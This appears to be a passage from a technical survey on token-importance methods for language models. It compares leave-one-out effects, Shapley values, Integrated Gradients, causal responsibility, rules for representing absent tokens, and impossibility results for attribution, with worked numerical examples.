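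A zero gradient therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model ignores the token, another token repeats it, or the token provides more evidence than the model needs. Deleting the token identifies the third case, but distinguishing the first two requires deleting it together with the token that might repeat it.

### Why Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on a and b but not on c and d

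The first term expands to 3a + 3b − 3ab, where −3ab corrects for counting the same fact twice. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that when the reference is zero, the Shapley value divides such a product equally among its tokens, whereas Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. In −3ab both exponents are 1, so both methods subtract 1.5 from each token's 3, leaving each with 1.5. In c·d² the exponents are 1 and 2, so Integrated Gradients gives c one third and d two thirds.

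Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every input and reference if and only if the function is a sum of two kinds of terms: products in which no variable has a power above 1, and functions of a single variable. The terms in a, b and e qualify, but c·d² does not. Functions outside this class can still produce a tie at particular inputs. For example, both methods give c and d one half each for c²d² here.

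Sun and Sundararajan also describe how the Shapley value turns into Integrated Gradients. They split each token's presence into k equal steps and add the steps of all the tokens in random order. For c·d², token c's average share is then (2k + 1)/(6k). Whole tokens (k = 1) give the Shapley value of 0.5, two steps give 0.42 and ten steps give 0.35. As k grows, the share approaches 1/3, the Integrated Gradients score.

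Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the unequal division fairer. Their example is the function x¹⁰⁰y, with x and y both equal to 2. The Shapley value gives x and y equal credit, which they call unsophisticated, while Integrated Gradients gives x 100/101 of the credit. The unequal division makes sense for quantities that vary continuously, such as a dose or a temperature.

The argument is much weaker for text, where a token is either present or absent. Replacing c·d² with c·d doesn't change the score of any prompt made of whole tokens, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the leave-one-out effects and Shapley values stay the same. But Integrated Gradients then gives c and d one half each, and the gradient for d falls from 2 to 1. The split into one third and two thirds therefore comes entirely from how the model treats embeddings that no prompt contains.

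Something similar can happen to a and b. Their maximum, max(a, b), equals a + b − ab whenever both are 0 or 1. Yet Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(a, b) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the path follows the line a = b, where the function has no gradient. For claims about prompts that the model could receive, then, the advantage of Integrated Gradients over the Shapley value is that it takes less computation, and its finer division of credit adds nothing.

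### This input or an average of partial inputs

When tokens are redundant, an importance score must describe either the actual prompt or an average over partial versions of it. Deleting token *a* has no effect on the model's output if *b* is present and lowers it by 3 if *b* is absent. The average of these effects is 1.5, but deleting *a* doesn't lower the output by 1.5 in any partial version of the prompt.

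People who want importance to describe the actual prompt can argue that zero is the correct score for an editor who wants to know what happens if this phrase is deleted. The zero is also useful to an engineer, because it shows that the model's answer would stay the same without the phrase.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, make it a principle that duplicated context gets no credit. Their score, RISE, measures the information that a piece of context gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context supplies, so exact duplicates both score zero. They argue that crediting every copy falsely suggests that several independent sources supported the answer, and that an attacker could make a planted instruction look influential by repeating it.

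The principle conflicts with how Sengupta and colleagues want to assign credit in their opening example. A traveller asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, C says to turn right, and the traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want A to receive the credit and B almost none. But B's advice contains everything in A's, so by their own result A also scores zero. If C contributes nothing either, as they say, no one's advice explains the left turn. Adding an exact copy of a text also reduces the original's score to zero, which contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the existing text unchanged.

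*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about dividing credit among language-model agents that work as a team, takes the opposite view. Leave-one-out effects would give no credit to agents with clones that can do the same job, just as they give none to two publishers who state the same fact. The paper holds that a reasonable division should give clones equal credit without reducing it to zero. The Shapley value does this. If the prompt states Curie's birthplace once, the phrase scores 3, and if it states it k times, each phrase scores 3/k and the total stays at 3.

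Repeating a fact does not raise its total Shapley credit, which partly answers Sengupta and colleagues. But repetition does move credit from one source to another. If one publisher states the fact once and another repeats it nine times, the second gets 2.7 of the 3 points. Each of the ten phrases scores only 0.3, below the 0.5 for c and d, so a heatmap of Shapley values would show the most important information in the prompt in the palest colour.

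The Shapley average also may not reflect the prompts a system receives. Suppose an application always includes a, and includes b in 90% of its prompts. Deleting a lowers the output by 3 in the 10% of prompts without b, an average of 0.3 across all prompts. The Shapley value is still 1.5, because its weights come from counting the orders in which tokens can be added, not from how often each partial prompt occurs.

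The strong claim is about this input, so a and b should both score zero under it, as long as nobody reads the two zeros as a statement about the pair. The average works for dividing up the 5 points.

### Overdetermined causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes that were each enough to produce it. The usual test in law is the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. It is the leave-one-out test applied to events, and it too fails when either cause alone is enough. In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if either had been absent, so neither passes the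 test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, in *Causes and Explanations*, allows the but-for test to be applied in changed circumstances. If there had been no lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause. The lightning counts as a cause by the same reasoning. To keep irrelevant events from counting as causes, the definition also requires that the match still be enough for the fire in the changed circumstances.

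Halpern's later definition is stricter because it lets the test hold other facts fixed at their actual values but not change them. The match and the lightning are then a cause only as a pair, and each is part of that cause. In the five-token example, the earlier definition makes a and b each a cause of the score of 5, while the later one makes them a cause only as a pair. Joint deletion also detects the pair.

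Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the earlier definition into a number. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. These six values add up to 6, so they are not shares. With a baseline in which everyone votes for the loser, the Shapley values are 1/11 for each voter in the first election and 1/6 for each winning voter in the second, and both sets sum to 1.

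Responsibility also preserves a distinction that the averages lose. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the forest fire under Halpern's later definition and reaches the responsibilities in this table:

| The fire needs | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one: a + b − ab | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
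| Both: ab | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

Each event has a Shapley value of one half in both cases, even though each was sufficient but not necessary in the first case and necessary but not sufficient in the second. Halpern and Pearl treat explanation separately from causation. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, either arsonist alone explains the fire when one match is enough.

When the model's output is a number, responsibility depends on which fact about that number is being explained. If the outcome is that the score is 5, the responsibilities of the five tokens are ½, ½, 1, 1 and 1. If the outcome is instead an answer the model gives whenever the score is at least 3, either a or b is enough to produce it. The other three tokens together contribute only 2, so no set of deletions can make c, d or e decisive. The responsibilities become ½, ½, 0, 0 and 0, which reverses the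 ranking.

The measure also depends on what counts as one change. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a variant that gives more weight to a voter who controls more votes. Someone analyzing a prompt would similarly have to decide whether rewriting a ten-token restatement of a fact counts as one change or ten.

A further problem arises when two causes are each sufficient but only one produced the effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of ½ if the description records only who threw, because it then doesn't distinguish her from Billy. If the description also records whose rock hit, her responsibility is 1 and Billy's throw is not a cause.

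A language model might likewise take Curie's birthplace from the first phrase and never use the second. None of the four scores could show this, because they depend only on f, which treats a and b alike. Sengupta and colleagues make this kind of claim when they want to credit A's directions and not B's. Testing it in a model requires intervening inside the network, for example by removing the first phrase while holding fixed whatever the network took from the second.

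### What the interventional Shapley value answers

The example also shows that a common description of Shapley values is wrong. Sarpong and Commey write that interventional Shapley values, which fill in absent features without regard to those present, show how the prediction would change "if I forced feature i to take its baseline value". Forcing a to 0 doesn't change the score, but a has a Shapley value of 1.5. Forcing c to 0 lowers the score by 1, twice c's Shapley value of 0.5. The description is right only for e, which doesn't interact with anything.

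The survey's own example, a model that multiplies two inputs, also contradicts it. With a reference of zero, each input has a Shapley value of 1/2, but setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1.

Sarpong and Commey describe the leave-one-out effect. "Interventional" refers to how an analyst obtains each coalition's value. In Janzing and colleagues' account, the analyst intervenes to fix the features in a coalition, records the expected output, and then averages the differences between coalitions. Each difference is the effect of an intervention, but the average mixes interventions in many different contexts.

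Elsewhere the survey comes closer, describing occlusion (replacing one part of the input with a reference value) as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition. It adds that this estimate is unbiased when the occluded features are independent of the rest. The five-token example uses a fixed reference, so statistical dependence has no effect, but the leave-one-out effect of a is still 1.5 below its Shapley value. The gap comes from the interaction between a and b in the function, which would remain even if the features were independent in the data.

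### Interaction scores and joint deletions

A joint deletion shows whether two tokens interact. If they contribute separately, the effect of deleting both equals the sum of their leave-one-out effects.

| Tokens deleted | Sum of separate effects | Effect of deleting both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| c and d | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| a and e | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference in the last column is the pair's interaction at the actual prompt. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive value indicates tokens that depend on each other for their effect. Five separate scores can't show this interaction, whichever method produces them.

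Analysts can also measure interactions from the reference, as in the earlier breakdown of "not good", where the two words had an interaction of −1.8. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this amount the pair's synergy, which is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 for a and b, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for c and d. They prove that only one complete breakdown of a function into such effects meets four modest conditions. One condition is that a group gets no interaction if its features have no effect when all features outside the group are absent.

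The Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians extend the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients to pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index uses the scores of coalitions, whereas Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, the rates at which one token's gradient changes with another token's presence. Both divide the same total, but differently:

| Method | a | b | a with b | c | d | c with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
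| Shapley-Taylor index | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2.25 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Integrated Hessians gives c and d individual credit, although neither has any effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this a flaw and propose a corrected version, which gives the same scores as the Shapley-Taylor index in this example. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs as an approximation of Integrated Hessians, but the numbers in the table are exact, so the scores differ because the two methods are defined differently.

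Pairwise interactions measured at the actual prompt can miss redundancy among three phrases. Suppose the prompt states Curie's birthplace three times. Deleting any two of the phrases causes no loss, so every pair has an interaction of zero at the actual prompt. Only deleting all three causes a loss of 3. The Shapley-Taylor index detects the redundancy, giving each phrase 3 and each pair −2, because it includes partial prompts in which some of the phrases are missing. Interaction scores therefore also require a choice between measuring at the actual prompt and averaging over partial prompts.

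Shapley values and leave-one-out effects can together help an analyst find sets of phrases worth deleting. A phrase with a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out effect near zero, such as a, may have a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt. The analyst can collect the phrases that state the same fact and delete them together. In the five-token example, this test supports a statement about this input: "Deleting both mentions of Curie's birthplace lowers the score from 5 to 2, and deleting either one alone leaves it at 5."

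## What stands in for an absent token

A language model can't read a prompt with a gap in it, so the analyst has to decide what the model reads when a token is absent. Deleting the token is only one option. Leave-one-out effects require this decision for each token and Shapley values require it for every coalition, but the plain input gradient doesn't require it. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function, which defines what absence means, as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

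### Four rules for text

Suppose a sentiment model gives "The film was not good" a score of −1, and an analyst wants the effect of "not". With invented scores, four common rules give four answers:

| Rule | What the model reads | Score | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was good | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Mask token | The film was ___ good | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Unrelated filler | The film was Tuesday good | 0.6 | −1.6 |
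| Fluent replacement | "really good" 70% of the time, "not good" 30% | 0.54 on average | −1.54 |

Deletion here leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. It can also change the facts. *TabSHAP* (2026) presents a method for explaining language models that classify table rows, and gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which changes the person's age to 0. The method therefore removes each field's label and value together.

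A mask token keeps the later words in place and also indicates that something is missing if the model was trained with it, as BERT and similar models were. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token, so analysts use a zero vector or a padding token instead.

Unrelated filler consists of tokens the model was trained on, but it may turn the sentence into nonsense, and the filler itself affects the prediction. A fluent replacement written by a model avoids the nonsense but may restore the missing word. Suppose the rest of a prompt makes "France" so likely that the writing model restores it nine times in ten and writes "Italy" otherwise. Restoring "France" has no effect, and the swap to "Italy" has the earlier effect of 4.50, so the average effect of "France" on the log-probability of "Paris" is only 0.45.

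In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five rules for handling removed tokens in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens under each rule and treated a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the resulting text was less like the model's training data. Mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens did best. On short film reviews, accuracy with BERT was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and accuracy with RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over replacements written by a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best rule.

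A replacement such as "dull" is new evidence against the original label, and a classifier should respond to it, so that last result doesn't show that fluent text is strange to a classifier. If the model that writes the replacements matched the data perfectly, averaging the classifier's predictions over them would give the best prediction the remaining words allow. The low accuracy may therefore come from poor guesses about the missing words.

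A more direct check is available when the model can run without the material. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It removes every image token under each rule and compares the resulting answer probabilities with those the model produces when given only the question. The smaller the difference, the better the rule imitates real absence. The same check would work for a retrieved passage, since a prompt without the passage is still an ordinary prompt. It would be harder to apply to a word in the middle of a sentence, because deleting the word usually leaves an unnatural sentence.

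### Marginal and conditional averages

Researchers who explain predictions on tabular data have argued for years about how to represent absent inputs, mostly over two value functions. Let S be the set of inputs treated as present.

- The marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], fixes the present inputs and draws the others from their usual distribution, whatever the present ones are. Many papers call it interventional.
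- The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the output over the cases in which the present inputs have their actual values. Its other name is observational.

In text, replacing a token with filler from unrelated documents roughly follows the marginal rule, while replacing it with a fluent alternative follows the conditional rule. A mask or a zero vector is a single fixed reference.

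Janzing and colleagues' example of two inputs that always agree shows how far apart the two can be. Each input is 0 or 1, equally often, x₂ always equals x₁, and the model is f = x₁. When both inputs are 1, the coalitions have these values:

| Inputs present | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₂ averages what it adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to x₁. Under the conditional rule, this average is ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, and x₁ also scores 0.25. Under the marginal rule, x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 0.5. The conditional rule thus gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses.

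The credit comes from the coalition that contains only x₂, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function, and adding x₂ changes that function's value even though changing x₂ never changes the model's output.

Marginal Shapley values average the effects of interventions over partial inputs. Conditional Shapley values don't use interventions, because the analyst selects cases in which x₂ is already 1 instead of setting it to 1. As a result, x₂ can get a positive score even if no change to it could affect the model's output.

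The same thing can happen with fluent replacements. Suppose a model's answer, "Warsaw", depends only on the word "Warsaw" in the prompt, which also contains the phrase "Poland's capital". When a coalition includes the phrase but not the name, the model that writes the replacements will often put "Warsaw" back, so the phrase gets credit for an answer it didn't influence. A leave-one-out test avoids this error because every other token stays in place. Replacing an unused token with anything then leaves the output unchanged, so the token scores zero.

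*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for the misplaced credit in a linear model with two inputs, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the model multiplies one input by β and ignores the other, the ignored input's conditional Shapley value is ½ρβ times that input's value, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. After rescaling, Janzing and colleagues' example has β = 0.5, ρ = 1 and both inputs equal to 1, so the formula again gives 0.25. If the correlation were 0.6, the ignored input would still get 0.15.

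Rozenfeld also shows that, with two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. All the credit of 0.5 goes to x₁ if x₁ causes x₂, and to x₂ if the causation runs the other way. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning introduces causal links based only on correlations. The identity is less surprising given that any Shapley value for two inputs averages two orders. But the practical point is still correct, because the unused input gets credit only through its correlation with the used one.

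### The case for conditioning

The marginal rule also has a serious weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the example of the two inputs that always match, it pairs x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0.

A second model, g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), shows how much this can matter. On real data the two inputs are equal, so g always agrees with f = x₁. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. The marginal values are 0.5 and 0 for f but 5.5 and −5 for g, because g gives extreme outputs when the inputs differ, which never happens in real data. Anyone who cares only about how a model behaves on realistic inputs has good reason to prefer the conditional values, which treat the two models alike. A defender of marginal values can reply that the models are different, since inputs of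 1 and 0 give an output of 1 from f and 11 from g, and an attacker or a careless user might enter them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue for marginal Shapley values when the explanation should be true to the model and conditional ones when it should be true to the data. They tested both on a model trained on a lending company's records, letting hypothetical loan applicants move up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring features. Marginal scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than conditional ones did. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average.

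Their other test simulated a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Of 1,000 genes, 40 determined the simulated response, but the model tended to rely on only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also give credit to correlated genes that the model doesn't use. This suits a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, who wants to learn about the biology rather than the particular model. Chen and colleagues note, though, that marginal values improve in a similar way when the training method spreads the model's weight over correlated genes.

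Conditional values can also reveal proxies. In a model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, body mass index got conditional credit even though it wasn't an input. An auditor might learn in the same way that a model's inputs carry information about a characteristic its developers left out. Chen and colleagues still think most explanations should be true to the model, and the strong claim is about the model.

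Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), they are highly sensitive to sparse data, and text is very sparse. Hardly any documents share ten given words in the same positions, so estimating the average requires another model to fill in the missing words. The scores then depend on that model as well as the model they are meant to explain.

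### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. It looks like Janzing and colleagues' version, but it intervenes on the real-world features and not just on the model's inputs, so setting one feature can change the others that it causes.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone, adding 10 rentals for each degree. The yearly average is 10 °C, winter days average 4 °C and autumn days 11 °C. On a day at 13 °C, the prediction is 30 rentals above average, whatever the season. The scores divide those 30 as follows:

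| Day at 13 °C | Marginal: season | Marginal: temperature | Causal: season | Causal: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | +30 | −30 | +60 |
| Autumn | 0 | +30 | +5 | +25 |

In half of the orders, season comes first and changes the expected temperature, so it receives half of the effect that passes through temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the marginal scores counterintuitive because those scores give both days the same explanation, although 13 °C is unusually warm for winter. Conditional scores would match the causal ones here. The two differ when a feature is correlated with one the model uses but doesn't affect it. For example, if a model predicts hotel bookings from the season alone, conditional scores still credit the temperature, but causal scores don't, because changing the temperature doesn't change the season.

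Causal scores require a causal graph of the features. Heskes and colleagues can work with a partial graph, but it is hard to say what the graph of a prompt would be, or whether one phrase in a letter caused another. Even with a graph, causal scores don't support the strong claim. Changing "winter" to "autumn" in the model's input doesn't change the rental forecast, although "winter" scored −30.

### Text unlike anything in training

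All these rules except a well-chosen real alternative can produce text that the model never saw in training. The usual objection is that a drop in performance may have been caused by this strangeness rather than by the lost information. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They argue that for a particular trained model, the cause is not in doubt, because the analyst replaced the tokens and that changed the prediction. A defender of the interventional position would agree.

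Hase and colleagues object that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. On text unlike the training data, the output also depends on other factors, such as the network's random initialisation. They call scores computed on such text socially misaligned, borrowing Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect.

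To illustrate this, they imagine training BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose the model gives "fine" a 0.6 probability of being positive and happens to give the lone mask 0.5. The effect of "fine" is then +0.1. If another training run gave the mask 0.7, the effect would be −0.1, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

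The objection is stronger against Shapley values than against leave-one-out effects. Removing one token from a prompt of 1,000 leaves nearly ordinary text, but the coalitions in a Shapley calculation lack half the tokens on average, and some contain only one. The objection is weakest against the strong claim, because replacing "France" with "Italy" produces a prompt that people do write.

### Random tokens as a control

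One reply to the objection is to compare the high-scored tokens with randomly chosen ones under the same rule. If strange text were the only reason the output changed, the two sets should do equally well. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes this comparison for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, the sentiment of long ones, the topic of news stories, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 500 examples, and the scores came from either attention weights or gradients.

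For each example, they kept the top-scored 20% of tokens and removed the rest, then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the original prediction than the top-scored tokens did, so tokens chosen at random would average about 50%. Suppose a model rates a review 0.78 positive, an empty input 0.50 and the top-scored tokens alone 0.72. Those tokens preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79%. If 46 of the 50 random sets preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

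The study used two rules for absence. Deletion cut the other 80% of the tokens. Infill replaced them with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away a label. It was therefore unrelated filler, not a fluent replacement written to fit the context. Some of the win rates for attention-based scores were:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
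| Qwen 2.5, sentence inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

With Llama 3.2 on sentence inference, attention scores looked excellent under deletion but slightly worse than chance under infill. The winning method also depended on the rule. Gradient scores had a win rate of about 83% under both rules, slightly below attention under deletion and far above it under infill.

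That gap of 44 points is an outlier. Attention's win rate was higher under deletion than under infill in two thirds of the 21 pairings of a model with a short-text task, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. On long reviews, the rate was higher under infill for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, while infill preserves its length.

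Of the 56 combinations of model, task and score under deletion, 18 had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. In four reviews that Basu and Chakraborty examined closely, gradient scores ranked a function word such as "a" or a verb such as "uses" above the adjectives that carried the sentiment. However, nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, so chance could account for several of them, and only two were below 40%.

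Random controls show whether the chosen tokens do better than others under a given rule for removing tokens, but they don't eliminate the rule's influence. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted but about 13% when they were replaced with unknown-word or padding symbols. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs and don't use masks for models that generate text from left to right. The random sets were masked in the same way, yet comparing against them didn't cancel the problem.

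They recommend reporting both rules and treating agreement as stronger evidence. This is sensible, but agreement does not test the strong claim, which is about necessity. ICE keeps the high-scored tokens and removes nearly everything else, so it tests whether those tokens are sufficient to preserve the prediction.

### Training the model on the inputs used to test it

Another approach is to train the model on ablated text, so that such text is no longer unusual input. One way is to remove the tokens that an explanation marks as important and then retrain the model. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the pattern of gaps can reveal the right label, so the retrained model may learn from the explanation instead of the text.

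Zheng and colleagues avoid the leak by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with tokens removed at random, without consulting any explanation. Their test then removes no more tokens than fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning removed up to 10 tokens in 100 and an explanation marks 30 as important, the test removes at most 10 of those 30, chosen at random. To check the method, they degraded explanations step by step with random noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the explanations in advance. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests, one of which sometimes rated random explanations above correct ones. But the results describe the fine-tuned copy, which may depend on its input differently from the original.

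*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) fits a lighter correction to the model's outputs on inputs with randomly removed features. It reports more accurate scores from SHAP and from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs.

Hase and colleagues instead train the model that people will use. Each training example appears twice, once whole and once with at least half of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the rules for representing absent tokens almost disappeared.

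Words also appeared less important in models trained on text with gaps. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the researchers used random search to look for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 56 points in ordinary models and 32 in those trained on text with gaps. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the ablated text being unfamiliar to ordinary models. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence remains, and so really does depend less on particular words.

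Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to every level of masking. They left half of each batch whole and masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets. Only these models consistently passed a statistical test of whether their internal activations on masked text resembled those on the kind of text they had trained on. On these models, leave-one-out scores were generally better than gradient scores at finding tokens whose masking hurt performance, though this comparison favours scores that come from masking. The method relies on a mask token the model already knows, so it doesn't carry over directly to models that write from left to right.

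Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea from the start of a generative model's training, which they require to include the kinds of altered input that analysts will later use to explain the model. Their Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, learns to write by restoring masked tokens, with a different random share masked in each block of text. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position", whereas an ordinary model doesn't learn to treat a zero vector or padding token that way. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

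This makes masking a token a fair test for that model, but not every score built on the mask is equally sound. Steerling-8B computes its token scores with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients at points along a path from the mask to the real token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe this path as made up of states the model was trained on, but in training each position holds either the mask or a real token. Steerling-8B, like any other model, was not trained on the points in between.

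Training on masks also affects the dispute over conditional averages, because it rewards a model for inferring the hidden words from the visible ones. In Janzing and colleagues' example, such a model would learn to use x₂ whenever a mask hides x₁. The coalition with only x₂ would then have a value of 1 and x₂ would score 0.25, as under the conditional rule, but the score would now reflect how the model behaves. The strong claim about x₂ could still be false, because the model may ignore x₂ whenever x₁ is visible.

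## Whether a score predicts what a change would do

Most importance scores compare the input with a reference, but people often use them to predict the effect of some other change. A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, or someone editing a prompt whether a different word would change the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large family of scores, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at such predictions.

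### Two functions with the same score

A feature can have a negative score even when raising it would raise the output. One example is the function f(x) = 0.75x² − x, with x = 1 as the input and x = 0 as the reference. The output is 0 at the reference and −0.25 at the input. A complete method's scores must sum to the difference between these outputs, so x, the only feature, gets a score of −0.25. But the slope of the function is 1.5x − 1, which is +0.5 at the input, so raising x from there raises the output.

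The straight line −0.25x has the same score and the opposite behaviour:

| | 0.75x² − x | −0.25x |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, x = 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score from any complete method | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slope at the input | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | −0.19 | −0.28 |

Both functions give the same output and score, so any rule that uses only these to predict the effect of raising x must give the same prediction for both.

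The curve belongs to the family axⁿ − x, which has a score of a − 1 and a slope of na − 1 at x = 1. With a = 0.75 and n = 10, the score is still −0.25 but the slope is 6.5. With a = 1 and n = 2, the score is zero and the slope is +1. A function that is 0 everywhere also has a score of zero, but its slope is zero too. Reversing the signs of the original example gives x − 0.75x², which has a score of +0.25 and a slope of −0.5.

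Two common inferences are therefore wrong. The first is that a positive score means increasing the feature raises the output. An applicant who believes this may change their income in the wrong direction. The second is that a score of zero means the output doesn't respond to the feature. A tester who believes this may clear a model that does respond to a watermark in the image. The score of −0.25 does correctly measure a different change, since moving x from 1 to 0 raises the output by 0.25.

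### The bound and the construction behind it

Kumar and colleagues had already found a positive Shapley value for an input whose increase lowers the output. To show that this problem affects every complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question, such as "Does a small increase in this feature raise the output?", as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and answers yes or no by applying any rule, which may be partly random.

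Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the rule works. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes among the models for which yes is correct. Specificity is its lowest probability of answering no among the models for which no is correct. Both are 1 for a perfect rule. A rule that ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

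The theorem states that for any rule based on complete and linear scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already reaches this bound. If a rule detects the behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, the rule will be right no more than about 10% of the time for some models that don't.

Two models with the same scores and different correct answers, such as the curve and the line, are enough to prove this. Suppose a rule answers yes with probability 0.3 when given a score of −0.25. It is then right 30% of the time about the curve and 70% about the line, so its sensitivity can't exceed 0.3 and its specificity can't exceed 0.7. The same argument works for any other probability.

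When a model has many features, completeness determines only the sum of their scores. Linearity extends the additivity axiom for Shapley values by also requiring that multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its scores by that constant. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, linearity lets us score each function separately and add the results. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give zero to any feature that a function ignores, so by completeness the one feature it uses gets the whole score, which is the function's value at the input minus its average value under the reference.

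The function's shape around the input hardly affects this calculation. We can therefore give it any slope near the input and adjust the function's values further away until the score reaches the number we want. If a tenth of the reference's weight lies outside the neighbourhood of the input, lowering the function by 10 there raises the score by 1. Doing this for every feature produces models with identical scores and any combination of local behaviours.

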